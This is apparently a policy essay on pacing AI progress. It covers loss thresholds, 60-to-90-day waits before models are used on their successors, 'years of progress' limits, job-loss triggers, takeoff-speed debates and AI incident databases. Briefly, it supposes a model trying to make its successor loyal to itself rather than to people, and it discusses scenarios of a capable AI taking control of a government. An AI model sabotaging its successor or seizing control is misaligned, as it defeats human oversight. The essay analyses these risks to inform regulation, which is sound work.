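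A sharp fall in pretraining loss is a good reason to look closely at a model, but a steady loss is no reason to relax, because the next gains may come from RL. Crossing a set level of loss should therefore trigger only a modest duty, such as letting evaluators test the model before RL begins and again afterward. If a regulator had stopped all training when OpenAI's loss began to plunge in early 2026, it would have acted on evidence that the capability indices didn't confirm. Ordering extra tests would have taken a few weeks of evaluators' time.

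Even then, the warning would come only months before the model's release. That is enough time for an agency that already has evaluators and the legal power to send them in, but not enough for a legislature to create such an agency.

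## Waiting periods and years of progress

Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and a contested federal case takes 33.7 months to reach trial. Because institutions need time to act, it seems natural to write a pacing rule in units of time. The rule could make companies wait before they use a new model in research, or it could count how many years' worth of earlier progress a company makes in one calendar year.

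### Sixty to ninety days

In a passage that Lifland reprints, Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data or make the arithmetic on chips more efficient, as they have for years. At the other, models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between the two, Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

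Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. According to Häggström, Amodei isn't willing to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

A waiting period set in days is the same length for every company, and each company knows when its wait will end. But if the rule covers only "significantly" more capable models, someone has to measure capability to decide which models must wait. Anthropic's best models have recently gained about 29 points a year on the company's capability index, or five points in roughly two months. If "significantly" meant five points, the exempt improvements could be as large as everything a company gains during a 60-day wait.

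annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a version that partly deals with this. It compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so a series of small improvements eventually triggers the rule. The clock starts when the company files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, and it prevents the company from swapping in a different model later. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some faults, such as those of swarms of agents, take longer to find.

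During the wait, the company may test the model for safety and continue training it. annawang considered blocking further training, but concluded that companies would then submit fewer versions for testing and stockpile unused algorithms. An auditor could also release a model early in an emergency, for instance to counter another model that is already causing damage.

### How a wait slows the loop

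A simple way to estimate the total delay is to multiply the wait by the number of models. Häggström does this for Anthropic's trial, assuming six more generations before AI gets out of control and no progress during the waits, and gets 6 × 14 = 84 days. With a 60-day wait, the same calculation would give 360 days.

But research doesn't stop during a wait. It continues with the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. Suppose AI helps so much that the speed of research doubles every *T* months when companies use each model immediately. With a wait of *L* months, researchers work with the model from *L* months ago. If speed now doubles every *T*′ months, the older model gives them 2^(*L*/*T*′) times less help, and each doubling takes longer by the same factor:

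*T*′ = *T* × 2^(*L*/*T*′).

Trial and error gives the values of *T*′:

| Doubling time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.2 months | 10.7 months |
| 24 months | 24.3 months | 25.3 months | 29.6 months |

A 60-day wait adds a little over a month to each doubling in every row. Research speed must double three times to become eight times as fast, so the total delay is about four months whether the process would otherwise have taken nine months or six years. The delay depends more on how much AI speeds up research in total than on how quickly it does so.

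Adding four months lengthens a nine-month period proportionally far more than a six-year one. This fits the AI Futures Project's expectation that such a rule will have larger effects when progress is fast and therefore more dangerous.

### What the forecasters found

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might automate its own research to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Lifland used the project's modeling to estimate delays for two earlier milestones: AI that fully automates AI research at the level of the best people, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

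| Wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and calls this generous. For the 14-day figures, Lifland assumes that companies keep up the wait throughout the period when AI takes over research. All of Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions.

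Gould and Bostock give the same reason for the short delay as the sketch above: research continues with a model only slightly behind the newest. Amodei called the wait "a control rod" for the automation loop, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The two sets of estimates agree well, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

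The forecasts behind them have moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027, although even the most optimistic of them had recently given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

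ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed one main assumption in a model derived from theirs. AI might learn quickly to judge which small experiments will work at a larger scale, since it gets prompt feedback, but slowly to judge whether a better score means a better model. Slower learning of the second skill moves the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That is a shift of 20 months, about five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

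So these dates are unreliable. The estimated length of the delay may be more reliable, because in the sketch it hardly changes with the speed of the loop. That estimate would still be wrong if companies got around the rule, or if AI contributed much less to research than the forecasters think.

A waiting period also slows progress more than some measures that sound stricter. Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while all other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the true delay may be slightly longer.

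### Waits and compute caps

Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on research's share of compute to cause a one-year delay. That is several times the effect of a 60-day wait, but either rule could be made stricter or looser. In the sketch, with a doubling time of six months, a nine-month wait adds about 14 months.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean (posting as elifland and romeo), compares the two kinds of rule more carefully. It distinguishes a lag, which lets researchers use only models that have reached a certain age, from a freeze, which bans models above a fixed level of capability from AI research. Lifland and Dean favor caps slightly, if at all, and say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine caps and lags, but if one were much more feasible, they would push for that one.

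They combine a cap with a lag or freeze because the cap slows research immediately, while the lag or freeze has more long-term benefits. A cap on the share of compute used for research loses its initial effect as companies buy more chips. A fixed wait holds a company back more as progress speeds up, because a 60-day-old model is then further behind the newest one.

How much either rule would do depends on what is driving progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which

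software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

with labor covering both people and AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Counting this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, whereas METR guessed about 80%, and concludes that this favors restricting compute.

Under this equation, a wait that reduced effective labor by a fifth would slow software progress by about 12%. The 15% cap, which cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4, would slow it by about half, even before counting the AI researchers that run on the same chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which extra researchers make no difference, so under that model a wait would have no effect.

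Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would nevertheless rather block internal use of models than move compute away from research. According to elifland and romeo, Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which risk assessments determine when a company may use a model. A fixed waiting period is a cruder version of the same restriction.

The AI Futures Project gives an example that supports Hubinger's preference. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people, reducing research compute would help somewhat, but the better response is to stop using that model until the company has a remedy. A restriction on internal use targets the model itself. An age rule delays a model capable of such sabotage from working on its successor, even if no one has assessed the risk.

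With a wait, as with a cap, someone has to decide what counts as capabilities research. The auditor has to judge this from what people asked the new model to do, which is hard when one conversation mixes safety work with research on better models. Larsen and Dean think their audited compute records could also help verify waits.

### Counting progress in past years

A waiting period never says how fast AI may improve. A rule could do so without a special unit by comparing a company with its own past. If some measure *m* rose by *r*₀ a year during a baseline period, then a later rise from *m*₁ to *m*₂ is worth

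(*m*₂ − *m*₁)/*r*₀ years of progress.

If a score rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period and rises by 25 this year, the company has made two and a half years of progress in one. For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as compute, the drafter would count doublings instead of points. A speed limit might allow "no more than one and a half years of 2024 progress in any calendar year".

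AI companies already use thresholds of this kind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets one for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "critical" level if, for several months, it brings about improvements the size of the step from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, which amounts to five years of progress at the 2024 rate every year. A research agent better than any human scientist would also count as critical.

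Anthropic's scaling policy uses a factor of two, meaning two years of progress in one year. Its October 2024 version measured progress by the growth of effective compute. The baseline was the average from early 2018 to early 2024, which Anthropic put at 35-fold a year, so two years of progress meant growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold. The later version that Cotra describes instead uses the fastest sustained earlier pace as its baseline.

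The choice of baseline can matter more than the factor it is multiplied by. Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared. Doubling the first pace gives a threshold of 12 points a year, which the industry has already passed, while doubling the second gives a threshold of 28 points a year.

The choice of measure matters even more, as some figures for recent progress show:

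| Measure | Baseline | Years of past progress made per year |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | 2025, up to August | 1.2 |
| Task horizon | 2019 to early 2025 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's capability index, as METR analyzed it | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Before February 2026 | 7.1 |
| Code shipped by Anthropic's engineers | 2021–2025 | 8 |

A limit of two years of progress per year would permit everything in the first three rows and forbid the rest. Shipping eight times as much code doesn't make the models' developers eight times as productive, so the last row is probably the least informative about the pace of AI. But a legislature that heard only "eight years of progress in one" might not realize this.

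Companies are publishing more figures that someone could convert this way. Anthropic released measures of the pace of development in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in November. OpenAI's measures include how much its staff use AI agents, how that use compares with the cost of human labor, how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run and how its capability index is changing. Most of these describe the research process, and a company can run twice as many experiments without learning twice as much.

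The baseline can even be fictional. Lifland and colleagues compare METR's estimate with *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might take over its own research, and find that AI's contribution to the speed of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. This makes the number vivid, but it depends on the scenario being right about how that contribution grows over time.

Measuring progress in past years solves one problem with scales. If Epoch multiplied every index score by ten, or added a hundred to each, the ratio of the recent rise to the baseline rise would stay the same. But the ratio still depends on how the scale spaces its scores. In the earlier example, where a model's success rate went from 50% to 80%, 95% and 99%, the third year contained 0.13 years of first-year progress when counted in percentage points and 1.75 years when counted in nines.

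The law would also need to fix the baseline permanently. If it allowed one and a half times the *previous* year's pace, a company that used the full allowance every year would be going about five times as fast after four years. Central banks made a similar mistake when they let base drift build up in their money targets. If a company could revise its old scores, it would want them to show rapid growth in the baseline period so that its current pace looked modest.

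Lawmakers can understand "two years of progress in one" much more easily than a drop in pretraining loss. The phrase also makes it natural to compare the new pace with what institutions handled before, though they weren't keeping up then either. The EU proposed its rules for high-risk AI in 2021 and they still didn't apply in 2024, when judges were already dealing with citations invented by AI. Limiting AI progress to its 2024 rate would still allow a pace that legislatures and courts had trouble with.

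### A month of delay and a month to adapt

In the earlier example, demand for an occupation falls by a quarter within a year and employers lay off 22.5% of its workers. If AI does this to clerks and a 60-day waiting period delays the whole decline by 126 days, layoffs stay the same as long as employers keep hiring as before. If employers anticipate the decline and stop hiring at once, another 0.9% of clerks retire during the delay and layoffs fall to 21.6%. Spreading the same decline over two years would reduce layoffs to 20%. Slowing the decline therefore helps workers more than delaying it, and much of the value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses the notice.

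Progress after the delay might also come in a larger step. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later if a government suddenly lifts the restriction or someone evades it, and if developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. The same conditions apply to waiting periods. If research speed would double every six months without a wait, repealing a 60-day wait would let companies use their newest models immediately and speed up research by about 21%. Repealing a nine-month wait would speed it up by about 79%, a much more dangerous jump. A government ending a long wait would do better to shorten it gradually.

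It also matters when the extra time comes. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause which ends before the critical period may add no time during that period, and could even shorten it. A standing wait avoids this problem because it applies throughout. The difference between Lifland's two medians suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would add perhaps one and a half to three months between the automation of AI research and AI that can do most office work. That would give people more time to study very capable systems, but few legislatures could pass a law that quickly.

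Courts and employers would also need access to the systems. If a company keeps a model to itself during the wait, they learn nothing about it, and the public eventually gets a larger improvement all at once. If progress is 14 index points a year, a company that releases a model every three months improves what the public has by 3.5 points each time, while one that releases every six months improves it by 7.

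*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarizes a remedy from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who would start the clock only when the company releases the model to the public. Releasing a powerful model is risky, since users might get around its safeguards, but Patel thinks that using it to build its successors is riskier, so a company that can't release a model safely shouldn't use it to build them.

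Otherwise, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releases that threaten office jobs may provoke a political reaction and companies may care more about reaching superintelligence first than about today's customers. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment firm Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026.

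AdamYedidia finds the proposal persuasive but doubts that a quiet period after release is strong evidence that a model is safe for RSI. That doubt seems right, because customers mostly don't ask a model to design its successor. The amendment does make a real difference for legislatures and employers, because people outside the company would have access to the model throughout the wait. Courts would gain less. Sixty days is long enough for someone to suffer harm and find a lawyer, but the median federal civil case takes 6.9 months.

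## Deployed economic impact

A pacing rule could respond to what AI does once people use it, whereas a waiting period delays a new model whether or not anyone would have lost a job to it. The effects of use are much closer to what workers experience and voters complain about, but "economic impact" can mean at least four things: how many businesses use AI, how much work AI could do, how much output or revenue it produces, and how many jobs it changes.

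Suppose an insurance company employs 100 clerks, and a new model could do half of their work. The company buys a few subscriptions as a trial. It now counts as a user of AI, and the model's developer earns slightly more, but the company handles as many claims as before and no clerk leaves. Two years later the company reorganizes, gives half the work to AI and cuts its clerks from 100 to 50, although it was already a user, the model is no more capable, and output is the same.

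### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, 25.0% did, according to the Census series reprinted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Other counts are much higher. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of businesses, workers and executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by number of employees. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds figures from the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey.

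| What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | October 19 to November 1, 2026 | 25% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% |
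| Organizations in McKinsey's worldwide survey that regularly use AI | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Much of the difference comes from company size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but the 0.9% with at least 250 employees employ more than half of all workers, and large firms use AI most. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), Ramp counts only payments, so it misses free tools and AI built into other software.

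A company that tried a chatbot once also counts the same in these figures as one that runs its whole claims department on AI. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week.

The measured adoption rate also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. The change in wording added about as much as a year of actual growth, which has been roughly eight percentage points a year under the new question.

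The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" because an executive order had renamed AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of businesses that reported using it fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the next survey. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% now answer "do not know", up from 10% to 11% at the end of 2025, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. A government that wanted to report slower adoption could presumably alter the questionnaire in more misleading ways.

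### How much work AI could do

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals compared the results with work by experienced people and rated the best model's work as good or better almost half the time. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The best agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard.

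Newer models do better, but the contrast is still useful. A freelance project consists of many tasks, and a client may reject the whole project because of one bad part. If a rule had capped "the share of work AI can do", the starting value from one of these tests would have been about twenty times the value from the other.

Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it released GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes.

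Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can use the best models very profitably, such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. Their benchmark covers those fields, and the best model scores 12% on it. Choosing fields this way is sensible for tracking the frontier, but it would serve a labor ministry badly because the benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, which employ a great many clerks.

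### Output and revenue

An AI company's revenue is easy to audit, but it is a poor measure of what AI does. If the price of using a model falls by three-quarters and customers use it three times as much, revenue falls by a quarter. A cap on revenue would then leave the company room to grow. The company could also keep its best model for its own research and earn no revenue from it.

Output is closer to what people care about, but harder to trace to AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

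The effects are this modest partly because people haven't used AI much. More than two-thirds of the executives use it regularly, but only for an average of an hour and a half a week.

### Jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok compares the answers:

| Survey | Employment rose | Employment fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
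| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

The share of firms that used AI more than tripled between the two surveys, partly because the second survey asked a broader question, yet slightly fewer firms reported any effect on jobs. These shares don't reflect how many jobs each firm added or cut, so a bank that cut 5,000 jobs and a bakery that hired one person to run its AI ordering system would cancel out.

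The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and sorted occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had a 13% relative decline in employment after generative AI spread, while older workers in the same occupations did not.

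The 13 percent is a gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, so some of it could come from growth in the less exposed ones. The researchers compared young workers within the same firms, which rules out the possibility that exposed firms were simply doing badly. Critics reply that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, both of which would hit junior programmers hardest, even within a firm. The researchers found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which weakens this objection but doesn't fully answer it. Later studies of graduates disagree with each other.

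Yotzov and colleagues report that executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while their employees expect employment to rise by 0.5%.

### A rule tied to jobs

A legislature could define the share of jobs that AI eliminates in a year as

*J* = (jobs lost to AI in the past 12 months)/(all jobs).

No company sets *J*, so if a rule capped *J* at 0.5%, nobody would know whom to punish for exceeding it. A trigger is more workable. For example, the rule could say that if *J* exceeds 0.5%, every frontier company must halve the share of its compute that goes to capabilities research until *J* has stayed below 0.5% for a year. *J* determines when the rule applies, but each company only has to control its own compute.

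The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so this trigger would take effect at about 800,000 losses a year. The executives' forecast of 0.7% over three years is about 370,000 a year, and the China shock was around 200,000 a year, so neither would set it off. A national trigger low enough to catch losses on that scale would also go off constantly by mistake.

Counting by occupation or region would work better. In the earlier example, an occupation could shrink by 2.5% a year through retirement alone, so a legislature might have the rule trigger when AI shrinks a large occupation faster than that.

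Existing proposals tie economic results to milder duties than slowing AI progress. The best known is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative technology could produce them, for instance profits above 1% of world output, which is now more than $1 trillion a year. Companies might agree because each thinks it is unlikely to earn that much, and because the promise costs nothing unless it does.

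Other measures would at least collect the data that a trigger needs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation is a reason. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter.

### Why such a rule appeals to people

A rule tied to jobs measures AI's effect on people directly, so it doesn't require a theory of how an index point or a drop in a model's loss will affect them. Losing twice as many jobs is also at least roughly twice as bad. And people who have never heard of a capability index can understand the measure, because they know whether their office is hiring.

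A trigger could also gain support from people who disagree about AI's future. Someone who thinks fears about jobs are overblown gives up very little by accepting a rule that applies only if mass job losses occur. The policy institute IFP similarly suggests that concrete thresholds for research automation might let people with different forecasts agree on a policy.

IFP would dislike a cap on jobs lost, though, because it wants pacing to move compute and talent away from the riskiest automated research and toward wider use of existing AI. A cap on AI's economic effects would push companies the other way. They could comply most easily by selling less AI to the public and using more of it in the laboratory, where it would help build the next model without adding to measured job losses.

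### Whether growth comes before danger

A rule based on economic effects works only if those effects appear before it is too late to act. AI researchers have argued for years about whether they will, in debates over "takeoff speeds", meaning how quickly AI goes from modest to overwhelming importance.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the usual growth rate of about 3% a year, output doubles in 23 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. He expects that before AI can transform the world in a year, weaker AI will already have made it much richer, and people will have noticed.

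Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, disagrees. The argument of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.
2. Certain AI capabilities would bring about that point after some delay.
3. Certain AI capabilities would also speed up economic growth after some delay.
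4. The two sets of capabilities may differ, and so may the delays.
5. Anyone who expects the two events to come together, or growth to come first, therefore has to show why.

Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios support the fourth step. Speeding up the whole economy requires factories, new products and AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining control of a government might take only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival powers might also hoard their best AI instead of selling it. Kokotajlo compares this to European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output didn't start growing rapidly until about 1850.

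The historical comparison is shaky. A commenter on another copy of the essay pointed out that world population growth had already risen from 0.09% to 0.18% a year by 1700, so something was speeding up. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of the argument still held.

In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo reports Christiano's more important reply, that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Christiano argues that companies will therefore be able to deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions exist.

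By late 2026 neither of Christiano's doublings has happened, so his definition doesn't yet give an answer. But little time remains if AI is close to matching the best human researchers, as the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2027. After 3% annual growth in 2025 and 2026, world output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to double over those four years, and nothing in the business surveys points to that.

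The surveys also count somewhat against Christiano's reply. AI companies now release better models every few months, while the share of American businesses using AI rises by about eight percentage points a year. Several generations of models therefore come out before another tenth of businesses starts using AI. This could change once agents can take over a whole job without the customer having to reorganize.

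Kokotajlo preferred to define a slow takeoff by conditions such as warning shots, widespread awareness of the risk and competition among several projects. The world of late 2026 fits that description fairly well. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was a warning shot, company employees and lawmakers are calling for limits, and several companies are close to the frontier. Economic growth is still ordinary, which supports the claim that growth is a poor guide to how far AI has come. Nobody can yet check whether the point of no return will come before growth speeds up.

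*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises another problem with Christiano's measure. If governments keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine, the world could have very powerful AI for some time without getting much richer.

### How capability and output separate

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, traces how AI investment affects economic output. Investment buys effective compute, which goes partly into training better models and partly into running more copies of them. Better models can take over more kinds of task, and more copies supply more "digital workers" for each task. AI, human labor and capital then produce the economy's output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

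Output can fall behind capability at several points along this path. A model may be able to do a task even though there aren't enough chips to run it for everyone. Companies also face adjustment costs, because building data centers and factories faster makes them more expensive. The tasks that AI can't do may also limit output, and how much they do depends on where displaced workers go. GATE lets users choose between two extremes, in which these workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labor force for good.

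That choice can matter a lot. Suppose 100 people make a product that requires ten tasks in fixed proportions, with ten people on each task, and AI takes over nine of the tasks at almost no cost.

- If the 90 displaced workers all move to the tenth task, output rises tenfold.
- If they leave the labor force, ten people still do the tenth task and output doesn't rise at all.

The AI is equally capable in both cases, but a trigger based on output would go off only in the first, where everyone still has a job, and one based on employment would go off only in the second.

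Real production is less rigid, and GATE has its own simplifications. It assumes that the set of tasks is fixed, so AI never creates new kinds of work, and that a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions. Real companies ignore useful tools out of habit, wait for a regulator's approval or don't trust the results, so the gap between what AI can do and what it does is probably wider than in a model of this kind.

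### Attribution and delay

American employers make about 60 million hires a year, so 800,000 jobs lost to AI would be hard to detect, especially if companies never advertised those jobs. Economists can estimate the losses by comparing occupations that are exposed to AI with those that aren't, but the argument over AI's effect on young programmers' jobs shows how long such estimates stay in dispute. A trigger based on one of these estimates could face years of litigation.

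Asking employers is quicker but less reliable. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. If reporting AI layoffs could slow the supply of better models, companies that depend on those models would have an incentive to understate AI's role and could blame the layoffs on the economy.

AI use is much easier to track than its effects. The Census Bureau finished collecting one round of survey answers on October 18, 2026, and published them four days later. Businesses can also predict their own use fairly well. Research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, found that just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% did so. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December to May, 20% to 23% expected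 to be using AI six months later. By early November, 25% were using it.

The Bureau has asked about AI's effect on employment only twice in three years. The second round of answers came out in spring 2026 and covered changes as far back as May 2025. A regulator who read them would have learned about the effects of models far weaker than the newest ones.

Even timely figures can mislead. In September 2025, Census data appeared to show AI use among large companies falling from about 14% to 12% over the summer. By October 2026, about 40% of them used it. The survey's broader question accounts for part of that rise, but the figure had already reached about 30% in February under the same wording. A regulator who relaxed the rules because of the apparent decline would have done so just before use rose sharply.

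### A backlog of unused capability

Businesses take time to adopt AI for the work it can do, which creates a backlog that could be dangerous if they caught up all at once. Suppose AI becomes able to do another 2% of clerks' work every year, and each year businesses adopt it for a fifth of the work it could do but doesn't yet. The backlog then settles at 10% of clerks' work, because a fifth of 10% is 2%. A labor ministry sees AI taking over 2% of the work each year, but 2.5% of clerks retire each year, so nobody loses a job.

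Suppose that businesses take up 70% of the backlog in one year. A large price cut could cause this, as could an agent that installs itself, or a recession that forces companies to carry out reorganizations they had put off. In that year, 7% of clerks' work shifts to AI, and employers lay off about 4.5% of clerks. These layoffs would happen even if every laboratory had stopped training new models the day before the year began.

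A trigger tied to jobs would go off at that point and cut research compute, which would not help those clerks. Even without a rush, if businesses kept taking up a fifth of the remaining backlog each year after AI development stopped, half of it would be left after about three years.

Nobody knows how large the real backlog is. Executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week are surely not getting everything they could from models that can finish a week-long programming task. But none of the models in Hong's test for Epoch AI met the standard for an employee, so many businesses may be holding back because AI isn't yet good enough for their work. If so, use will keep rising only as models improve, and slowing capability research would protect jobs. If businesses are just slow to adopt AI, slowing research would protect few jobs for the first several years.

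The cap on research's share of compute could itself release a backlog by freeing chips for customers. IFP wants existing AI to spread faster anyway, which would help because a backlog that businesses work through steadily can't arrive all at once. For clerks, it would be best if businesses adopted AI at about the rate clerks retire. A trigger tied to jobs could help with that if it required longer notice of layoffs, money for retraining or a slower rollout in the affected occupation, all of which apply to AI that already exists.

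## Incident rates

A pacing rule could count incidents in which AI causes harm and slow AI companies down when those incidents become too frequent. An incident usually has an identifiable victim and date, whereas economists may argue for years about whether AI caused a clerk to lose a job. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, for example, that company can sue or complain to a legislator.

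### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. beSpacific, which reprints the definition, lists four kinds of harm:

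- injury or harm to people's health,
- disruption of critical infrastructure,
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights,
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident but hasn't. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if luck or a late intervention hadn't prevented it.

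If a hospital lets an AI agent delete patient records without human approval, that is a hazard. If the agent starts deleting the wrong records and a technician stops it in time, that is a near miss. If a patient gets the wrong drug because the agent deleted a record, that is an incident.

### Two databases

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects reports of harms and near harms from AI in use. Anyone can submit a report, and editors give each event a number. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to scan the world's news and sort events into incidents and hazards. The database's numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, and the monitor showed about 17,600 events in mid-September.

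Part of that tenfold gap comes from what the monitor includes. In September it listed Amodei's call for slower AI progress as a hazard, because Amodei had warned of future harm. It listed the same call twice more under other headlines. If a pacing rule used this count, a public debate about pacing would make the rule stricter. The monitor's incidents also include a sea battle in which a Ukrainian drone destroyed a Russian one.

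The monitor's total isn't stable either. It was 17,629 when the newest entry was from September 14, but the OECD showed 17,048 when the newest entry was from September 16.

Editors choose more carefully, but their choices affect the count too. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025. Atherton gives 108 for the next three months and, in a later roundup, 148 for May to July 2026. The database's numbering then rose by 210 in about three and a half months.

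Atherton warns against reading the entries as a measure of how often harm occurs, even though they seem to show an acceleration. The 148 include a cluster from Kosovo because reports about an election there prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backward. The date of an entry can also be far from the date of the harm. For example, one of the 148 is a wrongful arrest from 2021.

The AI Incident Database also misses many incidents. By October, Charlotin's list of court decisions about invented citations had more entries than the database had for all kinds of harm combined.

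### From a count to a rate

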